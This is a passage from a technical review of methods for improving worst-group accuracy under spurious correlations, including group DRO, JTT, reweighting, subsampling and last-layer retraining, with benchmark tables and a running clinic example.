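| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
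|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
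| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both fitted almost every blond man in the training set and reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. Early stopping, a form of regularisation, raised that accuracy to 88.3% for group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% for ERM, so regularisation does not protect small groups by itself.

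Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO was 16.9 points better than ERM even though both fitted the whole training set. This is possible even though the two methods share the same zero-loss solutions, because an ordinary network can learn different features under different weights before it fits every example. Zhai and colleagues' proof that the weights do not affect the final model covers only linear models and very wide networks.

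The following year, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of the network instead of the regularisation, using group reweighting throughout. The narrowest network they trained on CelebA had a worst-group error of 12.4% on training images and 25.6% on test images. As they widened the network, its training error fell to zero and its average test error improved, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of image features. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

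### Memorising as few examples as possible

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a large network tends towards the solution that requires the least memorisation, even though it could learn the general pattern that the small network finds and memorise the few training examples that do not fit it.

In the marker example, a model that uses the marker has to memorise only clinic C's 20 patients, while one that uses the lungs has to memorise the 1,000 patients whose lungs suggest the wrong diagnosis. Memorising a patient requires a large coefficient on that patient's own input, and gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That solution therefore relies more on the marker, even though the lungs predict the diagnosis better at clinic C. Group reweighting does not change the number of patients each model has to memorise, because a patient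 with a weight of 450 still needs to be memorised only once.

The researchers prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many noise inputs. The sum of squared coefficients grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the reliable but noisier feature. If there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and the spurious feature is much less noisy, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a similar case with unlimited data, a small model trained with group weights has a worst-group error below a quarter.

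Their simulations show the same pattern with much less imbalance. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large models. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones. Larger models therefore do harm only when there is a misleading cue and the groups are unequal. If clinic C's patients followed the same pattern as everyone else, a larger network would not cause this problem.

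### Stopping short of a perfect fit

Early stopping and weight penalties both prevent the model from reaching zero loss, so the first step of the argument no longer holds. In the linear example, suppose the loss is half the squared error, the step size is 1 and the three sources have equal total weight. Within a few training steps, the coefficients are close to 0.13 for the marker and 0.77 for the lungs. The model is then correct for 90% of new patients at every source.

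The clinic's patients have large weights, so the coefficients on their own inputs grow quickly. Once the model can fit these patients using those inputs, their errors no longer offset the hospital patients' effect on the marker's coefficient. After about 160 steps, this coefficient overtakes the lungs' coefficient, and the model starts to classify every training patient correctly but misdiagnose every new patient at the clinic.

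A penalty can prevent this permanently. Suppose training adds μ times the sum of squared coefficients to the weighted average of squared errors. The model can then reduce a patient's error through that patient's own input, but only at a cost. Working out the best use of each patient's own input shows that a patient with weight w influences the marker and lung coefficients in proportion to:

w / (w + μ)

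If μ is much smaller than every weight, this is close to 1 for everyone, and the weights have no effect. If μ is much larger, the influence is proportional to w, as intended. Under group reweighting, a clinic patient has 26 times the influence of a patient from hospital A at μ = 0.001, and 169 times at μ = 0.01. The table shows the resulting models, with subsampling for comparison:

| Training | μ | Marker coefficient | Lung coefficient | Training patients right | New hospital patients right | New clinic patients right |
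|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Group reweighting | 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Group reweighting | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ERM | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Subsampling, 20 per source | 0 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The weaker penalty changes the coefficients but leaves training accuracy at 100% and doesn't improve the clinic's results. The stronger penalty improves them but makes the model misclassify a tenth of the hospitals' patients. ERM with the stronger penalty misclassifies all 20 of the clinic's training patients, much as ERM performed poorly on the smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

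Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss. If a regularised, weighted model still has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can make much difference. This matches what happened in practice, where Sagawa and colleagues had to raise the penalty coefficient from the standard 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1 on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, but early stopping did.

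### Changing the loss function

Weights lose their effect under the log loss because the loss falls exponentially as the score z rises. Wang and colleagues replace its tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. The weighted loss is then w/z, so a weight of 450 has the same effect as dividing the score by 450, however large the score becomes. They prove that a linear classifier trained with this loss converges to a solution that depends on the weights, even when it fits every training example.

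The usual weights are too small for this loss. In a simplified two-class problem where one class is τ times as large as the other, the error is low when the weight on the rare class is about τ³. For a ratio of 10 to 1, that means a weight of 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In the same problem, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on neural networks that they trained past 100% training accuracy without regularisation. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten cats for every dog. The other used 2% of CelebA, including only 33 blond men, which makes it one of the few tests with a group nearly as small as clinic C. Weights had little effect with the log loss, but with the new loss they improved test accuracy on both tasks, and larger weights improved it further. The weighted new loss beat the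 weighted log loss by up to 9%.

Much of this advantage disappears if training stops early, because weights then work under the log loss too. With early stopping, the new loss was still significantly better on cats and dogs, but not on CelebA. The new loss is most useful when there is a reason to train to a perfect fit. Another option is to divide the scores of different classes by different constants during training, which also changes the solution that a linear classifier converges to. Adding constants to the scores doesn't change that solution, because under the log loss it is equivalent to weighting.

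### Why discarding examples still works

Subsampling gives most examples a weight of exactly zero, so the second step of the argument no longer holds. The model doesn't have to fit the discarded examples, so a different solution now requires the least memorisation. With 20 patients from each source, using the marker still means memorising 20 patients, but using the lungs now means memorising only 6. The lung coefficient rises to 0.75 and the model is right about 90% of the clinic's new patients, with no penalty or early stopping.

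In Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones when trained on subsampled data, but a higher one when trained with group weights. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images with group weights. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

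*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation that does not involve memorisation. With a single input, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. If each class follows a bell curve, the most extreme of 20 examples is on average 1.9 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 9,980 is 3.9. The boundary therefore shifts by half the difference, about one standard deviation.

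If the centres are eight standard deviations apart, this shift raises the small class's error from about 0.003% to 0.13%. Keeping only 20 examples of each class moves the boundary back to the middle. Weights cannot move it back, because they do not change which examples are most extreme.

The benefit of discarding data depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range, even a small sample includes points near the ends of the range, so discarding data makes little difference. When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the larger groups' more extreme points tilt the decision boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that with enough of this extra spread, the classifier approaches the one that would be best if there were no minority groups.

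They then retrained the last layer of a network on subsampled data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the features to the four directions with the most variation. The distributions of these features had long tails, as the theory requires. But they compared subsampling with ERM, not with group reweighting. The improvement could come from balancing the groups in any way, so the test does not show that discarding data is better than weighting it.

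### Pretrained models and last-layer retraining

Most models today are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned for a specific task. Pretraining alone does not avoid the problem. Sagawa and colleagues used pretrained image and language networks, and group DRO still did no better than ERM on CelebA when they fine-tuned the network until it fitted the training set.

Pretraining can still change the outcome, because the final model in Zhai and colleagues' theorem depends on the starting point. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses this for a simple kind of linear network. In such networks, the result of fine-tuning depends mainly on which inputs the pretrained model used and in which direction, rather than on how strongly it used them. Even so, training may need to stop early, after the model has learned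 the rest of the true pattern but before it starts to use spurious inputs.

Brief fine-tuning is a form of early stopping, so weights can have a large effect in it. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this early effect in networks that could fit all their training data. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which presents a method related to group DRO, recommends treating the weight penalty as part of the protection for small groups and tuning it accordingly. It also recommends training without group weights for at least the first epoch. Early losses can be high simply because the model has not yet learned useful features, so they are a poor guide to which groups are hard. Weighting may therefore be useful only for a fairly short period, after the first losses have settled and before the model has memorised the small groups.

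Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, still concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes. The evidence is more favourable for last-layer retraining, which refits far fewer parameters. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* applies its weights only at this stage, partly because weights may not change a large network trained in full.

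The error-equalising weight that Stromberg and colleagues derived grows as the last layer gets larger relative to the data. Let π be the rare class's share of the examples, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. For squared loss, the formula is:

weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With 20 rare examples among 10,000, the usual weight is 499. The formula gives 539 for a layer with 3 inputs and 997 for one with 20, and the weight grows without bound as the number of inputs approaches the earlier limit of 40. The last layer of a large network has far more than 40 inputs, but many of them are redundant. When Stromberg and colleagues trained a network to recognise straight hair in CelebA, three directions accounted for 99% of the variation in its features. They then retrained the last layer on only 20 images. For three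 inputs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8, and the larger weight gave much better results on the class with the higher error.

Retraining the last layer on held-out examples has improved worst-group accuracy even when the groups in those examples were as unequal as in the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that did not support one possible explanation, that gradient descent finds a maximum-margin classifier on the new examples that relies less on the spurious feature. The last layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and margin size predicted group accuracy poorly.

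Group balance was a much better explanation. Last-layer retraining did no better than ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it did far better when the held-out set was more balanced. Qiu and colleagues' method upweights held-out examples that the first model predicts poorly, and Hill and colleagues conclude that it works mainly because these weights make the groups more equal. Weights can therefore be effective in the last layer, where training usually stops long before the limit at which they would stop mattering.

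Retraining only the last layer does not guarantee this, however. The last layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 inputs. If a fifth of the patients in the running example were held out, the layer would have 2,000 examples to fit, and it could fit them all exactly unless many of its inputs were redundant. With squared loss and long enough training, the weights would then have no effect on the result. Qiu and colleagues guard against overfitting with a penalty that keeps the new coefficients close to the original ones.

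## What the methods score on shared benchmarks, and how tuning changes the ranking

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on how carefully researchers tune each one. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set from three comparisons from 2019 to 2021. In all three, the researchers chose training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

| Comparison | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
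|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% | – | – |
| | Group reweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% | – | – |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 82.0% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
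| | JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| | Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| | Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| | Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| | Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| | Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group reweighting here means balanced sampling across groups, while the two class methods balance the labels instead. Liu and colleagues report the same group DRO scores as Sagawa and colleagues on the first three benchmarks, so the two comparisons contain only one set of group DRO results there.

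In Liu and colleagues' comparison, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 percentage points below ERM's, and group DRO's was 2.8 points below. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, JTT's mean score was 0.6 points above ERM's, or 9% of the gap.

### A stronger baseline

The main difference between the two comparisons is ERM's score. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark and ran every combination five times. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, up from 72.6% in the earlier comparison, and 79.7% on CelebA, up from 47.2%. JTT's score did not rise on either benchmark. Much of JTT's original advantage therefore came from a weaker ERM baseline.

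The search covered the learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and number of epochs, and the paper does not isolate which of these helped ERM. The penalty alone is not enough, because Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM setting on CelebA used a penalty coefficient of 0.1, and Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model scored 37.8% with the same value.

The equal budget of 50 combinations also covered a smaller share of JTT's options, because JTT has two extra settings. On the image benchmarks, the listed learning rates, penalties and batch sizes allow 105 combinations for ERM, and the extra settings raise this to 1,890 for JTT. Fifty draws can cover almost half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. The smallest upweighting factor on the list was 4. A factor of 1 would have made JTT identical to ERM, so if the list had included it and the validation set was reliable, JTT should not have fallen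 behind ERM on CelebA. JTT's score there was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points across the five runs. A more thorough search might have found a better JTT model, but anyone with a limited budget would face the same difficulty.

Group DRO's score on Waterbirds instead fell from 91.4% to 87.1%. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the adjustment for group size, which had helped on this benchmark, but Idrissi and colleagues do not list it among their settings. This difference may explain the drop, but so could chance, since the standard deviation is 3.4 points.

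### Balancing the classes

Class reweighting draws each label equally often and needs no group labels in training. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 2.1 points more than JTT. JTT clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, where class reweighting did just as well. This fits the earlier finding that JTT's error set on CivilComments consisted mostly of toxic comments, the rarer class.

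Class balancing works on these benchmarks partly because small groups, such as blond men in CelebA, often belong to a rare class. The examples from a small source may not be concentrated in one. If clinic C has the same proportion of pneumonia patients as the hospitals, class reweighting leaves the clinic's share of the total weight at 0.2%.

Class subsampling, which discards examples until the labels are equally common, had the lowest average. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it and suggest that it may discard too many examples from the worst groups. This explanation is plausible for CivilComments, where the method drops 87% of the harmless comments. It explains the low score on Waterbirds less easily, because waterbirds on land, the smallest group, belong to the rarer class, so all of them stay in the training set.

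MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so class subsampling discards only about 300 of the 206,175 sentence pairs and is practically the same method as ERM. It still scored 2.7 points lower, so differences of two or three points in this comparison may be largely due to chance rather than to the methods.

### Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI

Group DRO has the highest average in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, but only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and group reweighting scored 69.6%. MultiNLI was the only benchmark on which the three methods that use group labels in training differed significantly. On the other three benchmarks, group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%. Sagawa and colleagues had found an even larger gap between group DRO and group reweighting on MultiNLI, with group reweighting slightly below ERM. They suggest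 that reweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

Idrissi and colleagues offer a different explanation as a conjecture. Only 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, so the spurious correlation is mild and the model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups removes the correlation but also sharply reduces how much of the data the model can learn from. Group DRO can correct the correlation more gently. They illustrate this with a single pair of sentences, which they describe as cherry-picked, that group DRO classified correctly and the two balancing methods did not.

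The conjecture fits subsampling better than reweighting. Subsampling keeps 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues argue that reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because many examples from the large groups are never drawn. But their best reweighted model trained for two epochs. If each epoch has as many draws as there are training pairs, about two thirds of the pairs in the large groups would have been drawn at least once. Even so, the two methods scored less than a point apart.

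Nguyen and colleagues provide further evidence against lost features as the whole explanation. They trained a network with ERM on 70% of the training data, then retrained only its last layer on the other 30%, using each of the three methods in turn:

| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
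| Subsampling | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |

All three methods used the same features here, and group DRO still led by 11 points on MultiNLI. It also led by about 10 points on CivilComments, where it had no advantage in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

Another possible reason is that equal weights match the groups' difficulty poorly on MultiNLI. In Liu and colleagues' results, ERM correctly classified 94.5% of contradictions with a negation word, the easiest group, and 77.0% of contradictions without one. Equal group weights raise the easiest group's weight in the loss from 5% to 17% and cut the harder group's from 28% to 17%. Group DRO would tend to do the opposite, because it gives more weight to groups with higher losses. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

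### Group labels in the validation set

Every score so far depends on group labels in the validation set. To test how much these labels matter, Liu and colleagues also chose settings for JTT, CVaR DRO and learning from failure (LfF) by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. LfF is an older method that trains two models side by side and upweights examples on which the first does poorly.

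| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned for average accuracy, JTT lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, which put it below an ERM model tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy usually selected weaker penalties and longer training, and reweighting has little effect under those conditions.

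Idrissi and colleagues repeated this test for all seven methods. They also measured what happened when they allowed only weak regularisation but still selected models with group labels. The table subtracts the losses they report from the four-benchmark averages:

| Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned for average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
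| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT does worse than ERM, and subsampling overtakes group DRO. Subsampling also loses the least when regularisation is weak. ERM with group labels only in the validation set (73.5%) beats group DRO with group labels only in the training set (65.6%). A researcher with group-labelled training data could avoid the second situation by setting some of that data aside for validation.

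The validation set does not always have to be large. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on random fractions of the usual validation sets:

| Benchmark | Full set | One fifth | One tenth | One twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption says the drop with one twentieth of the validation set occurs on CelebA, but in the reported numbers it occurs on Waterbirds. One twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 images, while one twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60. Only about seven of those would be waterbirds on land, so one image could change that group's accuracy by 14 points.

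If some group labels are available, using part of them for training may work better than using them all to tune JTT. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with ERM, retrained its last layer with group DRO on half of the labelled validation examples, and used the other half to select a model. With 5% of the validation labels, worst-group accuracy was 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, compared with 76.0% and 82.2% for JTT. With the full validation sets, the method beat JTT on all four benchmarks. The paper lists JTT's CelebA score as 88.1% instead of the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported, so it understates the method's gain on that benchmark.

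### Computing cost

JTT trains two models, so it took a median of 74 minutes per epoch in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 39 for ERM, class reweighting and group DRO.

Subsampling makes each epoch much shorter but may require more epochs, so epoch length alone can exaggerate how much training it saves. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model trained for 175 epochs on 224 images, or about 39,000 image passes, while the best group DRO model trained for 6 epochs on 4,795 images, or about 29,000 passes. On CelebA, however, subsampling needed about 45,000 image passes and group DRO about 2.5 million.

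Searching for good settings multiplies the computation required. In Idrissi and colleagues' search, the best and fifth-best settings differed by 0.4 to 2.7 points for methods that used group labels in training, and by 0.9 to 15.7 points for methods that did not. A smaller search is therefore less risky for group reweighting, subsampling and group DRO than for JTT or class reweighting. Retraining only the last layer can reduce the computation for each trial. Nguyen and colleagues found that it needed little tuning, whereas applying group DRO to the full network required a search for the right penalty. Even after that search, full-network group DRO using the same 30% of the data did no better than last-layer retraining on any benchmark, and it was more than 10 points worse on Waterbirds and CelebA.

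### Individual reviewers as groups

The ranking is less clear when the groups are sources. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, predicted star ratings from the text of reviews and treated each reviewer as a group. The test reviewers did not appear in the training data. These are the accuracies for the worst-off test reviewer:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
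|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Yelp | 18.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% |
| IMDB | 15.0% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

Group DRO clearly helped only on Yelp, and JTT scored below ERM on the other two datasets. The differences on Amazon are tiny, since with 75 reviews per reviewer the three scores equal 9, 7 and 6 correct predictions. Worst-group accuracy was also a weak basis for choosing a model, since 37.5% of the 16 JTT models were tied on it. Rankings based on several of the worst-off reviewers usually predicted test results better.

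### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Group DRO and JTT remain common baselines. Both appear in *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which covers medical images without group labels, and in *AIA²* (2026), which still tunes JTT on a small validation set with group labels. But newer papers do not always rerun the older methods. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists the same average accuracies for group DRO as Liu and colleagues (2021).

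Scores copied from different papers can mislead when the papers calculate averages differently. On Waterbirds, the 2025 table gives average accuracies of 93.5% for group DRO and 84.1% for ERM, whereas Liu and colleagues had ERM ahead at 97.3%. This is probably because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Applying those weights to their group accuracies for ERM reproduces the 97.3%, while using the more balanced mix of the test set gives about 86%.

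Last-layer methods have become strong competitors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* presents a method that learns a weight for each example used in this retraining. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 1.0 point higher than DFR's with the same number of group labels, and it also beat group DRO, which needs more labels.

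Other recent results show that group DRO can reduce performance. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), both group DRO and balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy with some group definitions and lowered it with others. In *STaR-DRO*, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 2.11 points for the main categories and 1.35 for the subcategories.

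### Eight training examples in the smallest group

We can learn little from the standard benchmarks about a source as small as clinic C. An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, comes much closer to this case. They built eight training sets of 800 images with only eight images in each minority group, and used validation sets of 200 images with two in each minority group. They also used a naturally small medical dataset of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images.

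They first trained a network with ERM, then tried to correct it with several methods, including DFR and group DRO. The best on average was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender had co-developed. It alters images until the model changes its prediction. If a teacher judges that the correct label has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. In the "symmetric" versions of the data, the cue is misleading for 2% of both classes, while in the "asymmetric" versions it matches one class 98% of the time and is evenly split in the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy on much larger test sets, except for the follicles:

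| Task and misleading cue | Version | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| | Asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | Symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| | Asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; gender | Symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
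| | Asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | Symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| | Asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of a follicle; its size | Original data | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Across the eight constructed datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 19% before correction to 31% with DFR, 46% with group DRO and 63% with CFKD. However, CFKD had the advantage of information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data.

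Group DRO did best when the cue was the hospital that supplied the tissue, but it barely helped when the task was to classify blond hair. In the asymmetric version of that task, it raised accuracy on blond men from 40.6% to 43.0%, or four more correct out of 165 test images. Using the full CelebA dataset, with its 1,387 blond men, Sagawa and colleagues had reached 88.9% with group DRO and 47.8% with ERM.

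Delzer and Bender attribute the weak results partly to the small number of minority examples. Eight photographs can hardly represent a group's variety, especially when the relevant features are complex. In line with this, DFR worked much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

The study also differed from the usual setup in ways other than sample size. Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but here it had to correct models, most of which already fitted every training image. Their losses were close to zero, so group DRO and DFR had little to change. There was more to correct on the follicles, where the original model was right on only 81.6% of the images that DFR used. DFR also usually retrains on new examples. Nguyen and colleagues had shown that this makes a large difference for group DRO on CelebA, where retraining the last layer on images the network had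 already learned gave 69.2%, compared with 90.6% when retraining on new ones. The study therefore shows that these corrections can fail with eight examples, but not how much of the failure was due to sample size. It did not test JTT or group reweighting.

Because the validation set had only two images from each minority group, model selection also depended largely on chance. On the symmetric smiling task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic method, even though only 20% of the images this method assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

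## Sources with too few observations to learn from

Weights change how much each observation counts in training, but they add no information about a source. If each of clinic C's 20 patients counts as much as 450 from hospital A, the model still has only 20 patients from which to learn how the clinic differs.

A simple regression shows the limit of reweighting. Suppose every source follows the same linear relation, except that each has its own intercept, a constant added to the predictions for that source. The best estimate of the clinic's intercept is the average difference between its 20 patients' outcomes and the predictions from the shared part of the model. Giving all 20 patients the same weight has no effect on this average because the weight cancels out. It does change the estimates of the shared coefficients, but makes them less precise.

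### A source's own data and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as the sum of three terms:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks only as the group's own data grows, while the second shrinks as data from any group is added. The last term, δ_g, does not shrink. The learning curves that Chen and colleagues used had only the first and last terms.

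In the regression with separate intercepts, the expected squared error at a source is approximately the noise variance times (1 + 1/n_g), plus a term that grows with d/n, where n_g is the number of observations from that source, n is the total number of observations and d is the number of shared coefficients. If the noise variance is 1 and there are ten shared coefficients, estimating the clinic's intercept adds 1/20 = 0.05 to its error, and estimating the shared coefficients adds about 10/10,000 = 0.001. Doubling hospital A's data would reduce the clinic's error by about 0.0005, while adding another 20 patients from the clinic would reduce it by 0.025.

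Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets with two groups each, and the relative size of the terms varied widely. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the error on each group depended almost entirely on the number of images from that group. For the animals, the fitted first term falls from 0.19 at 500 images to 0.05 at 10,000. In a set of book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more. With 50,000 reviews, half of them about history books, the second term contributes 0.11 to the fitted error for history books and the first only 0.01. Pooling can therefore help small sources more in some tasks than in others.

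The fits describe general trends, but a range of parameter values can fit the same data. The smallest group size in the fits is between 50 and 2,500, depending on the dataset, so they provide no direct evidence about a source with 20 observations.

Extra data from other sources can make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on images from several studies to recognise malignant skin lesions. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. They measured performance on the other studies by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. The AUROC was 0.890 when they trained on everything and 0.905 when they left SONIC out.

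### Collecting more data or adding weight

A source's influence on the training loss is its share of the data times the weight of each of its examples. Clinic C can therefore reach a third of the total weight with 20 heavily weighted patients or with 3,333 patients of ordinary weight. The two objectives are the same on average, but the effective sample size is 176 with the 20 patients, compared with 10,000 with the 3,333.

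Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this for estimating the loss of a fixed model. Whatever influence each group is meant to have, the estimate is most precise when each example's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of losses in its group. If losses vary equally in all groups, every example should have the same weight, and the number of examples should set each group's influence. If the clinic's losses vary twice as much as the hospitals', it is best to collect data from twice as many patients there and give each half the weight. Upweighting a group is therefore a substitute for data that researchers could not collect from it.

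Collecting extra data from small sources can also improve average accuracy. Under the formula above, with the same exponent p for every group, the data that minimises the average error contains group g in proportion to:

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Here γ_g is the group's share of the population that the model will serve. Suppose the three sources supply future patients in the same proportions as the current data, p is 0.5 and σ_g is the same for every source. The best sample of 10,000 patients then includes 137 from clinic C instead of 20. This change reduces the part of the clinic's error that depends on its own data by 62%, and the corresponding average across all patients by 4%. The average falls because an extra patient from the clinic reduces the clinic's error much more than an extra patient from hospital A reduces hospital A's.

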